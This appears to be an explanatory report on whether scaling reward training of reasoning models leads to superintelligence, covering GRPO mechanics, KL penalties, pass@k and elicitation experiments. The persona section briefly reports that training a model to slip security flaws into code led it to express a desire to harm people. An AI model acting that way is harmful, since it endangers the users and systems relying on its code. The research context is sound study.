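# Would scaling reasoning models lead to superintelligence? The dispute over what post-training adds

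## The two questions in dispute

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working at length before it answers. Developers train one by giving a language model many problems whose answers a program can check, then adjusting the model so that the working that led to correct answers becomes more likely. OpenAI's o1 brought the approach to wide attention in 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a similar model, R1, and its training method in January 2025. The method is now standard for mathematics and code.

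Researchers disagree about what this training does and where it leads. Some expect that scaling it up with more problems and more computation will produce superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Others think the training only selects among behaviours the model had already learned from text, so its gains must run out.

The dispute involves two questions. The first is whether reward training, as this report calls the method, gives a model abilities it lacked or only makes existing abilities appear reliably, which researchers call elicitation. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) frames this as a choice between the model coming to solve individual problems that were out of its reach and mainly becoming more likely to produce correct solutions it could have produced before. *What RL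 Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) still describes the matter as debated. The second question is whether much more of the same training would lead to superintelligence, which an answer to the first would inform but not settle.

### How a reasoning model is made

A reasoning model usually goes through four stages of training. In *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, a lecture from a course on post-training, Lambert uses the question "What is the sum of all the prime numbers below 20?" The answer is 77, and the question is simple enough to follow through all four stages.

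In pretraining, the developer trains a network to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. That text includes lists of prime numbers, explanations of them, and exercises with worked solutions. A network predicting what follows "2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17" lowers its error by giving a high probability to 19. To predict the rest of a worked solution, it needs something like the solver's procedure. *The Persona Selection Model*, by the Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), similarly argues that a network cannot predict the moves of varied chess games well without learning the rules.

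Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but doesn't necessarily answer questions. After the question about primes, the most likely continuation might be the answer, or it might be the next exercise on the worksheet. Even a fully trained model behaves much like a base model when a prompt lacks the usual chat formatting. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without that formatting, it wrote the closing lines of a computer file that might have contained such a request.

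Mid-training continues the process on selected or synthetic text, often worked solutions. The network might see thousands of passages in which a solver rejects 9 and 15 because 3 divides them and keeps a running total of the rest. The model then produces such working far more often in its own continuations. This complicates the argument about mechanism, because the "base model" in an experiment has often already had mid-training. An ability that seems to come from reading the internet may come from a few billion tokens that a developer chose to teach it. Lambert relays a finding from MiMo, a model by the Chinese company Xiaomi, that the share of mathematics and code in the text used before reward training limits what reward training can achieve.

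The next step is supervised fine-tuning. The developer supplies example questions with good answers, such as a list of the eight primes followed by "Their sum is 77", and trains the model to imitate those answers. After this training, the model reliably responds to a question with an answer.

The last stage is reward training (in full, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), in which the model writes its own attempts at a problem. Each attempt contains a chain of thought, the step-by-step working before the answer, which can run to thousands of tokens on hard problems. In Lambert's example, the model tests numbers from 2 upwards to find primes, then adds the primes, getting running totals of 5, 10, 17, 28, 41, 58 and 77. A program extracts the final number and gives a reward of 1 if it matches the correct answer, 77. An attempt that mistakes 9 for a prime gets 86 and receives no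 reward. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek checked only R1's final answers for correctness, not the steps before them, though it also rewarded proper formatting and keeping to one language.

Developers sometimes skip a stage. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reward training directly to a base model, without supervised fine-tuning, and the model still developed long chains of thought. It trained the full R1 on example answers before applying reward training. "Post-training" covers all training after mid-training, whether it uses examples or rewards.

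Suppose the base model reaches 77 on the toy problem in one attempt out of five, and the trained model reaches it every time. This is elicitation, and hardly anyone doubts that reward training does at least this much. The dispute about mechanism is over problems that the base model would not solve in any feasible number of attempts. If the trained model solves those, the training has added something, at least for practical purposes.

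Reasoning models also gave developers a new way to scale, by increasing inference compute, the computation a model uses when it is run rather than trained. Developers can use more of it for longer chains of thought or for more attempts at the same problem. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, earlier models such as the original GPT-4 gained little from instructions to think for longer. Reward training made longer thinking more useful. "Scaling reasoning models" can therefore mean using more computation in reward training, at inference, or both.

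### What would count as superintelligence

Forecasters use different capability thresholds. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, use "top-expert-dominating AI" for systems better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is close to the definition of superintelligence given above. Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, reserves "superintelligence" for AI that is *much* better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks (*AI Futures Model*, 2025). Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, set a higher threshold still, requiring a system more capable than large organisations of humans. Some forecasts concern much more modest milestones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, for instance, reports when forecasters expect AI to succeed 80 per cent of the time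 on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more.

These differences matter when people compare forecasts. A model that could outperform any individual mathematician, programmer or lawyer would meet the lower thresholds but might still fall short of what a company of ten thousand people can do.

"Lead to" is also ambiguous. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence: scaling up existing systems, a paradigm change, large collectives of AI agents, and recursive improvement, in which AI improves AI. Reward training might never produce superintelligence directly but still produce a system good enough at AI research to find the method that does. For this reason, Lifland and colleagues forecast a "superhuman AI researcher" separately. They set the threshold at roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than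 on the best human researchers working without AI.

### Four combinations of answers

Either view of the mechanism can go with either forecast.

| | More reward training leads to superintelligence | More reward training does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It only elicits | Pretraining already holds enough | Gains stop at the base model's repertoire |
| It adds abilities | Reward training works as it did in games | The new skills stay narrow |

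Someone who thinks reward training only elicits abilities a model already has can still expect superintelligence from it, if pretraining supplies enough of them. The training text covers nearly every field in which experts write, and no person has mastered more than a small part of it. Base models also perform far below their capability. For example, Marks and colleagues note that a base model trained on both good and bad code often writes bad code, because good code is not always the most probable continuation. If there are similar gaps in medicine, law and physics, closing them all would give one system an expert's skill in every field.

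Reliability adds to this, because small error rates compound over long tasks. A model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will complete a chain of a hundred dependent steps about once in 170 tries. At 99.9 per cent, it will succeed nine times in ten without having learned any new kind of step. The argument is weakest in assuming that long combinations of familiar steps can go beyond what human experts do, which seems more likely in mathematics than in running a hospital.

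Others accept the elicitation premise and infer a ceiling from it. If training only raises the probability of outputs the base model can already produce, the gains end when those outputs have become reliable. The way reward training works lends this some support, since a problem on which every attempt fails offers no success to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* points out that the problems that most need new patterns of reasoning therefore give no signal, but argues that a well-chosen sequence of problems can get round this. The sceptics also cite experiments in which base models catch up with their trained versions when allowed enough attempts.

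Even if the sceptics are right, the ceiling would apply to a particular base model, and developers keep building better ones. Their position is therefore strongest as a claim about reward training alone. Lambert's list of the field's open questions includes how far reasoning training can go without better pretraining data.

Those who believe that reward training adds abilities, and expect superintelligence from it, usually cite games as evidence. Marks and colleagues point to work from 2017 in which networks that began with random weights reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go without learning from human games. Because the networks had no pretraining, they had no existing abilities for reward training to elicit. In an essay from early 2025, Epoch AI compared reasoning models with Go programs in the years just before DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, when more computation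 brought rapid gains that surprised most forecasters. Epoch AI also saw plenty of room for growth, since by one estimate DeepSeek had spent only about $1 million on reward training for R1, while leading laboratories often spent tens of millions on pretraining a single model.

The games show that reward can create ability from nothing, but it is less clear that they are a good guide to language models. A Go program that plays against itself always has an opponent of its own strength, and the rules determine who won. Training a language model this way requires a supply of problems at the right difficulty and a way to check its answers.

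That difference is the basis for expecting new abilities without superintelligence, which was the main prediction of the same Epoch AI essay. The essay predicted that reasoning models would become superhuman at what it called pure reasoning tasks, for which pretraining text contains ample relevant material and a program can easily check solutions. Mathematical proof and standard programming problems fit this description. Teaching a robot arm to load a dishwasher does not, because each attempt can take minutes and yields only one piece of feedback. Video editing does not fit either, because its finer points are not written down and judging an edit requires expensive human labor. The author thought that most economically valuable work resembled video editing more than proof.

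The essay also predicted that reasoning models would not automate AI research end to end within a few years, because much of that work depends on slow experiments. Lifland and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. If they are right, reasoning models may not stay narrow, because AI research is the one narrow skill that models could use to develop the others.

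### Where the elicitation idea came from

The idea that post-training mostly exposes what a model learned in pretraining is older than reasoning models. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named it the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. It holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment, here meaning the training that turns a base model into an assistant, teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a small number of examples should be enough to align a model.

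To test this, they fine-tuned Meta's LLaMa, a base model with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 prompts paired with answers. Three-quarters came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote 200 themselves. They used no reinforcement learning. Crowd workers then compared the resulting model with other assistants on 300 new prompts, and judged its answers equal to or better than those of GPT-4, the leading model of the time, in 43 per cent of cases. They judged its answers equal to or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in 65 per cent.

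This is good evidence that a base model needs little help to become a pleasant and knowledgeable assistant, but it is weak evidence about reasoning. The prompts asked for things like travel plans and alternate histories, and the judges chose the answer they preferred, which is quite different from checking whether a proof is correct.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) later varied the number of post-training examples in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. On mathematics problems, a handful of examples fixed the style, but accuracy kept rising as they added more. They called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to isolate the shallow part of alignment and add only that to a base model. This made the model safe and inoffensive, but it still did worse than the fully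 aligned model on school mathematics and on questions that test truthfulness.

Part of the trouble is that nobody had defined "superficial" precisely. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that supporters had offered three kinds of evidence: that adapting a model takes few examples, that it changes few parameters, or that careful control at the time of use can replace training altogether. The paper proposes a definition from algorithmic information theory, which measures complexity by the length of the shortest program that does the job. Under such a definition, a change that contains very little information can still have an enormous effect, much as a short password can open a large archive. The elicitation view of reasoning models has the same ambiguity. "Only elicits" may mean that the training changes little in the network or that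 it achieves little, and the first can be true without the second.

### Selecting a character and selecting an ability

The persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues set out in February 2026, is easy to confuse with the elicitation view. They propose that a network learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, because text is full of people, and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users interact with. Their evidence is about character. For example, training a model to slip security flaws into code can lead it to express a desire to harm people. Their explanation is that the sort of person who would write such code is malicious, so the training makes the Assistant more malicious in general. Researchers have also found that an internal direction marking Assistant-like behaviour already exists in models before post-training.

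This leaves open where a model's skill comes from. A novelist can decide that a character is a brilliant mathematician, but can write out the character's proof only if the novelist can find it. Similarly, when an assistant miscounts the letters in "strawberry", Marks and colleagues attribute the error to the limits of the underlying network, not to the character it is playing. They also state that the persona selection model does not rule out new capabilities in post-training. Their example is that no character in the pretraining text knows the syntax that Anthropic's models use to call software tools, so the model must learn it later.

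They treat "post-training as elicitation" as a separate hypothesis about abilities. If true, it would make their account of character more complete, but they think how far it holds is very poorly understood. They cite a 2025 study in which language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining text as evidence for elicitation, and another from that year in which small models appeared to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch as evidence against it. They expect the case for elicitation to weaken as developers put more computation into post-training. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter version for general readers, raises a similar worry that longer and more intensive post-training could make models' characters less like the personas they started from.

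## How reward training learns from a model's own attempts

In reward training, a model learns only from the difference between its own successful and failed attempts, with no worked solutions to copy. This is the main reason to think such training must eventually stop improving the model. The strength of that reason depends on the details of the algorithm. The most widely used is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and later used to train R1.

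### One update, step by step

A harder version of the earlier problem is to find the sum of all the prime numbers below 1,000. The answer is 76,127. Solving it requires finding and adding 168 primes, and a single mistake usually makes the total wrong.

The model first writes a group of attempts at this problem. The attempts differ because the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives 8 and 16 as the usual group sizes, though DeepSeek used 64 in its original experiments. A program then checks each final answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Suppose one attempt in a group of 16 arrives at 76,127.

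Next, the algorithm calculates an "advantage" for each attempt, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Here the mean reward is 1/16 (0.0625) and the standard deviation is about 0.242, so the successful attempt gets an advantage of about +3.87 and each of the 15 failures gets about −0.26. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) shows that if a share p of the attempts succeed, each success gets √((1−p)/p) and each failure gets −√(p/(1−p)). The rarer outcome therefore gets the larger advantage in absolute value. If 15 of the 16 attempts had succeeded, the one failure would have received about −3.87.

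The last step changes the network's weights to make every token in the successful attempt more likely, given the tokens before it, and every token in the failures less likely. The strength of the update is proportional to the attempt's advantage, which is the same for all its tokens. So if the successful attempt first listed 91 as a prime and then noticed that 91 is 7 × 13, the update reinforces the mistake along with the correction. This should partly even out over many groups, because uncorrected mistakes are more common in failures.

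Bay and Yearick proved that the whole update equals the group's standard deviation multiplied by the difference between two average directions, one that would make the successes more likely and one that would make the failures more likely. The standard deviation is greatest, at 0.5, when half the attempts succeed, so the model learns most from problems of medium difficulty. With one success in 16 attempts, the standard deviation is about half that. An update based on one success is also noisy, as *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) points out, because everything the model learns about success comes from a single attempt, including its quirks.

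### When every attempt fails

Now suppose that none of the 16 attempts reaches 76,127. Every reward then equals the mean of 0, so every advantage is 0. The group gives the model no information about how to solve the problem, however close some attempts came.

A group in which every attempt succeeds gives no signal either. Bay and Yearick calculated that on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured success rates, about 44 per cent of groups of 8 attempts would be all correct or all wrong. The all-wrong groups are the more serious loss because they come from the problems the model most needs to learn, while the all-correct groups only waste computation on problems it can already do.

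The chance of getting at least one success falls quickly as a problem gets harder:

| Success rate per attempt | Chance that a group of 16 contains a success | Average number of groups needed to get one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 16 | 64% | 1.6 |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 7 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 63 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0016% | 62,500 |

If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, and nothing else changes that rate, a training run that returns to the problem ten times has about a 15 per cent chance of producing at least one correct answer. At a success rate of one in a million, the first correct answer would take about a million attempts on average. If each attempt is 10,000 tokens long, that is ten billion tokens. Researchers call the difficulty of finding such rare successes the exploration problem.

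*Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) reports that a model trained with ordinary GRPO solved only about 35 per cent of one set of hard problems within 16 attempts. It calls the problems with almost no successes the "dead zone". *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared two versions of GRPO at many points in training and found that relative performance tended to be worse when a larger share of problems had no correct attempts (a correlation of −0.86). This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a worse model will fail more problems completely, whatever makes it worse.

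*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect in a simulation, where ordinary GRPO quickly learned the easy problems and made no progress on the hard ones. The paper also proves, for a simplified model, that the expected number of visits needed to learn a problem grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the initial success rate. Partial hints can reduce this to roughly the logarithm of 1/p.

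*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reward training, warns that a model can learn from fewer of its training problems as it improves. The model starts to always solve problems it used to solve half the time. The developer then has to find new problems, unless some of the impossible ones become merely difficult at the same rate.

A better algorithm cannot remove the basic difficulty. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) reduce the popular methods to one loop: choose some problems, have the model answer them, label the answers good or bad, and fine-tune the model on the result. They show that, with right-or-wrong rewards, each method maximizes the probability of a correct answer, and the methods differ only in how they rescale that probability. The oldest, REINFORCE, uses the probability itself. Fine-tuning on correct answers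 alone roughly uses its logarithm, and GRPO the arcsine of its square root.

The rescaling affects how much hard problems count in training. GRPO and the logarithmic method both give rare successes extra weight. But a success has to occur before it can receive any weight, and in a group of 16 no attempt can have an advantage above 3.87, however low the model's true success rate is. Davis and Recht conclude that the base model "must already perform non-trivially" for fine-tuning on correct answers to help. They write that if neither the model nor the engineer can produce correct answers, no version of the algorithm, however sophisticated, can overcome that lack.

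That limit is firm, but narrower than a ceiling on ability. The model needs some successes on its training problems, but nothing in Davis and Recht's argument requires it to start with a success on every problem it will eventually solve. They also mention that an engineer can supply correct answers when the model has none.

### The penalty for leaving the base model

A second argument for a ceiling comes from a penalty that developers often add to the reward. The penalty grows as the trained model's probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the model as it stood before reward training. Its purpose is to stop training from damaging the model in pursuit of reward. Training then aims to maximise

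average reward − β × divergence from the base model

where the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. This objective has an exact solution. For any given problem, the best possible model gives each answer a

new probability proportional to base probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

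Dymetman (2026) gives a short proof in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. The objective equals a constant minus β times the divergence between the trained model and the distribution in this formula. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when the trained model matches that distribution exactly.

With a right-or-wrong reward, the formula multiplies the weight of every correct answer by exp(1/β), leaves the weight of wrong answers unchanged, and then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. If β is about 0.145, exp(1/β) is about 1,000. Suppose the base model answers correctly 1 per cent of the time. Before rescaling, the correct answers then have a total weight of 10 against 0.99 for the wrong ones, so their probability rises to about 91 per cent. If the base model answers correctly only once in a billion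 attempts, the same factor raises the probability to about one in a million, which is still too low for anyone to notice the improvement.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Invisible Leash* that the formula also preserves the balance among correct answers, because it multiplies the probability of each by the same factor. If the base model reaches correct answers by a standard method nine times as often as by an unusual one, so does the ideal trained model. Dymetman shows that as β shrinks towards zero, the solution approaches sampling from the base model and discarding every wrong answer, which is the elicitation view in mathematical form.

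It is much weaker as a description of real training runs. The size of the factor depends on β. DeepSeek's original GRPO experiments used 0.04, and exp(1/0.04) is about 72 billion. With a reward of 1, the formula would then raise the probability of a one-in-a-billion answer to nearly 99 per cent. This calculation is rough, since those experiments used a learned reward model and GRPO rescales rewards, but it shows that a penalty of ordinary size need not hold a model near its starting point. The formula also describes the best possible model, which training can approach only if it finds correct answers to reinforce, so a model that never samples the one-in-a-billion answer will not reach 99 per cent, whatever the value of β.

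Many developers have also dropped the penalty. In *Lecture 10* of the post-training course, Lambert lists the recent GLM-5 and Kimi models among those trained without it. When Lambert and colleagues trained a model to work in a computer terminal, they found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they removed it.

Without the penalty, the objective scores all correct answers equally. Dymetman notes that a model that always gives the same correct answer scores as well as one that keeps all the base model's variety. Training could in principle settle on a method the base model hardly ever used, but in practice it still tends to stay close to the base model. Lambert cites work by Shenfeld and colleagues which found that, among the many models that would solve a new task, training on a model's own attempts favours those closest to the original. This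 tendency sets no fixed limit on how far a long run can move the model.

### What "already in the base model" means

Sceptics often say that a trained model's solutions were already in the base model. Taken literally, this is true of every solution to every problem. A language model chooses each token using a softmax, a function that turns the network's scores into probabilities, none of them exactly zero. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is never zero either.

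If a network with random weights gives each of the 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary about the same probability, its chance of writing any particular 1,000-token proof is about 1 in 10^5,000. The proof is "in" the network only in the sense that random sampling could produce it, so nobody would describe training the network to write it reliably as elicitation.

The claim is meaningful only with a budget, a set number of attempts within which the model has to produce the solution. A model's effective support is the set of solutions it produces often enough to turn up within a feasible number of attempts. Wu and colleagues use a similar idea, empirical support, which is the set of questions a model answers correctly at least once in a stated number of attempts. If the success rate per attempt is s, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − s)^n, so a solution with a success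 rate far below 1/n rarely turns up.

Repeated failure can't prove that a model is unable to solve a problem. If a model fails 8,192 times in a row, one can be 95 per cent confident only that its success rate is below about 0.037 per cent, or 1 in 2,700. The true rate might be 1 in 5,000 or zero. Common sampling settings also exclude the least likely tokens at each step, which can make a rare solution impossible to produce even if the network gives it a small probability.

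Some disagreements about elicitation are really about the budget. Suppose training raises a model's success rate on a problem from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 2. Someone who allows the base model 256 attempts will see an ability appear, while someone who allows a million will see an old one become reliable. They agree about what happened to the probabilities. (Experiments of this kind usually report pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts.)

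The right budget of attempts per problem depends on the purpose. Someone who wants an answer today can use only a few. In training, the relevant budget is the number of times the model will attempt the problem during the run, often a few hundred at most. A laboratory with an automatic checker and one valuable problem to solve can reasonably use far more. The training budget seems to me the most informative for judging what reward training adds, since it determines what the algorithm can find and reinforce.

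### Why many updates can go further than one

*Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) states that exploration is limited because a model can improve only on attempts it has already sampled. This holds for each update, but every update changes the model that generates the next set of attempts.

DeepSeek's researchers fine-tuned a small model on correct answers sampled either from the initial model or from the current version as training went on. The two methods did about equally well early in training, when the versions were still similar, but sampling from the current model was clearly better later. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey by Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), likewise attributes the continued gains to the model's freedom to explore beyond its initial distribution.

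A penalty tied to the original model can still stop this process. Mroueh analysed repeated GRPO updates with a fixed reference model, assuming that each update reaches its exact optimum. Under his equation, with a strong penalty (β = 1), a model that starts with a success rate of 20 per cent jumps to about 75 per cent, then settles at about 68 per cent. The limit is always higher than the starting rate, but depends on it.

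Developers can update the reference model during training. The iterative version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, for example, periodically replaces it with the current model. In the earlier example, where each round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1,000, four rounds would raise its probability from one in a billion to one in a million, one in a thousand, 50 per cent and finally 99.9 per cent. This assumes that each round reaches its optimum, but in the first round the model would almost certainly never produce a correct answer.

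A model can get past that point by learning from other problems. All its answers come from the same weights, so an update on one problem changes its behaviour on others. Suppose a weaker model handles each prime correctly 92 per cent of the time. To sum the 168 primes below 1,000, it needs 168 correct steps in a row, which it manages about once in 1.2 million attempts. Reward training on that problem alone would make no progress. But the model correctly sums the eight primes below 20 about half the time, and a model learns fastest from GRPO at that success rate.

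Suppose training on short sums raises a model's accuracy to 99 per cent per step, and the gain carries over to long ones. Its success rate on the long sum would then be about 18 per cent, and a group of 16 attempts would contain at least one success 96 per cent of the time. The long sum would have moved from far outside the model's effective support to well within it, without the model first having to solve it by luck.

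A sceptic can fairly reply that training only made familiar steps more reliable. The example also assumes that the improvement transfers from short problems to long ones, which experiments would have to test. But it shows that a model's starting success rate on a problem doesn't determine whether reward training can teach it to solve that problem. That depends on whether there are easier problems that use the same steps, and whether the model sometimes gets each step of the hard problem right.

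## What repeated sampling shows about base and trained models

Researchers test whether reward training adds abilities by giving a base model and its trained version the same problems, allowing both many attempts at each, and checking whether the base model ends up solving as many as the trained one.

### Measuring success over many attempts

The usual measure is pass@k. For a single problem with a success rate of p per attempt, and k independent attempts, it is

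pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model's pass@k on a benchmark is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct, averaged across all the problems. Researchers don't know the model's exact chance of solving a problem in one attempt, so they sample n attempts, count the correct ones, and calculate the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n would include at least one of them. A model with 3 correct answers in 1,024 attempts at a problem has an estimated pass@256 of 58 per cent on that problem.

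Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. At large k, the measure depends mostly on how many problems have a success rate above roughly 1/k, and it hardly matters how far above. Accuracy and pass@256 can therefore move in opposite directions. Suppose a benchmark has just two problems:

| | Base model | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success rate on problem A | 30% | 90% |
| Success rate on problem B | 2% | 0.05% |
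| Benchmark pass@1 | 16% | 45% |
| Benchmark pass@256 | 99.7% | 56% |

Training has nearly tripled the model's accuracy, because the model now solves problem A reliably. But the base model would almost certainly solve problem B within 256 attempts, while the trained model has only a 12 per cent chance of doing so. The base model scores higher overall when each model gets seven or more attempts per problem.

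Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, suggests how training could do this to a problem like B. When the model attempts B in groups of 8, 85 per cent of the groups contain no success and so give no training signal. Meanwhile, updates on easier problems change the same weights and make the model favour its usual methods more strongly. The rare method that works on B can disappear before training has reinforced it often enough. Zhou predicted losses mainly on problems the base model solves about 0.2 to 10 per cent of the time, and experiments with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B model fitted that prediction.

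### The Tsinghua experiments

The best-known evidence for the elicitation view comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), by a group based mainly at Tsinghua University. The group compared models before and after reward training in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B, alongside versions that other researchers had trained with GRPO. They also tested two trained models, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, that did especially well on AIME, a hard American competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The six mathematics benchmarks ranged from school word problems (GSM8K) to the 2024 AIME. The number of attempts per problem, k, went up to 128 on some benchmarks and 1,024 on others.

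The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts (k) grew, typically into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. On AIME, the trained models' lead of nearly 30 points eventually disappeared. Yue and colleagues found much the same in programming and in mathematics problems with images.

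They also compared which problems each model had solved. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved just one that the base model did not.

These comparisons used models that different groups had trained in different ways, so Yue and colleagues also ran their own training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems, with 8 attempts per problem at each step, and tested it on 821 problems from the same collection and on MATH500, a separate benchmark of 500. With GRPO, the results were:

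| Training steps | Same collection, pass@1 | Same collection, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

The drop from 69.1 to 63.9 per cent is a loss of about 43 problems, while accuracy nearly tripled. On MATH500, however, the trained model slightly outperformed the base model at k = 256 after 150 steps, as did the versions that Yue and colleagues trained with five other algorithms. One of these, Reinforce++, also beat the base model on the 821 problems, by 69.7 to 69.1 per cent. These leads are a handful of problems each and might vanish at larger k, but they don't fit the paper's statement that base models consistently do better.

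For every algorithm, the trained model's accuracy was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. So if reward training only elicits abilities the base model already has, these runs elicited well under half of them.

### Would the base model have written the same solution?

Two models can solve the same problems in different ways, so Yue and colleagues compared the models' solutions using perplexity, the exponential of a model's average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 1 means the model predicted every token with certainty, and higher values mean it assigned the tokens lower probability on average. They had the base and trained models write 16 solutions to each of two AIME problems, then measured the base model's perplexity on all of them. The trained model's solutions fell at the low end of the range for the base model's own. Yue and colleagues concluded that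 the base model was very likely to produce such solutions itself.

Low perplexity doesn't show that the base model was likely to find a solution, because perplexity is an average over tokens. In a 1,000-token solution, the base model might give 990 routine tokens a probability of 95 per cent each and ten decisive ones a probability of 1 per cent each. The perplexity would be only about 1.10, but the chance of the base model making all ten decisive choices would be 1 in 10^20. The chance of finding the method would be higher, since other wordings could express the same idea, but perplexity doesn't measure how much higher. Comparing the base and trained models token by token is more informative.

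Wu and colleagues also provide direct evidence that perplexity is a poor guide to what a model can solve. They measured the perplexity of solutions written by Claude Sonnet 4, meaning how surprising a small model found them. It was 1.65 on olympiad questions that the small model had failed in thousands of attempts, and 1.70 on 2024 AIME questions that it had solved. The comparison is rough because the questions come from different benchmarks, but low perplexity did not mean that the model could find the solution.

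Yue and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on this test. Given up to 1,024 attempts, their base models produced correct answers to nearly all the problems that the trained models solved.

Yue and colleagues concluded that current reward training makes models find correct answers more efficiently but gives them no fundamentally new reasoning patterns, and that the base model limits what the trained model can do. They contrasted this with distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger one. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its base model at every k they tried. This is a useful control because it shows that pass@k can rise when a model has learned something new. They limited their conclusion to current methods and suggested that longer training, better exploration or repeated interaction with an environment might do more.

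*DeepSeekMath*, the 2024 paper that introduced GRPO, had already reported the same basic pattern. Reward training made the model's most common answer across many attempts correct more often, but it did not improve pass@k. The paper compared the trained model with an instruction-tuned model, not a raw base model. DeepSeek's researchers thought the training made correct answers more frequent without improving fundamental capabilities, and suspected that this was partly because they had used a narrow set of questions and a simple sampling method.

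### A more able model can have less variety

Pass@k rewards variety as well as ability. Suppose a model becomes much better at judging which method suits a problem, and now uses its preferred method every time. When its judgement is wrong, it makes the same mistake in all 256 attempts. A weaker model that picks methods haphazardly will eventually try the right one. The weaker model would score higher at large k, even though most people would call the first model more capable, and the first model might also be the better starting point for further training.

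Yue and colleagues tested a version of this objection. They raised the trained model's temperature, which makes its choice of tokens more random, until its output matched the base model's in entropy, a standard measure of variety. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. They took this to mean that lost variety explains only part of the decline.

The test is weaker than it looks because more randomness in tokens does not necessarily mean more variety in methods. If training has pushed a method's probability close to zero, a higher temperature will mostly produce new wordings of the remaining methods. Wu and colleagues found that some trained models became more uncertain about individual tokens while their final answers became less varied. Matching the two models' token-level randomness would not correct for that loss of variety.

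The loss of variety also seems partly avoidable. Zhou changed GRPO so that a problem gets the normal update only if the base model solves it at least once in 8 attempts. On all other problems, training only penalises the model for moving away from the base model. Across three training runs, this gave higher accuracy and higher coverage at large k than ordinary GRPO. Some of the decline that Yue and colleagues measured may therefore come from a flaw in the usual training method. However, Zhou's method preserves rare solutions, and Zhou does not claim that it finds new ones.

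### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A benchmark that checks only final answers counts lucky guesses as correct, and a large k gives a model many chances to guess. Someone guessing whole numbers from 0 to 999 at random would have a 64 per cent chance of getting a given AIME answer right at least once in 1,024 attempts.

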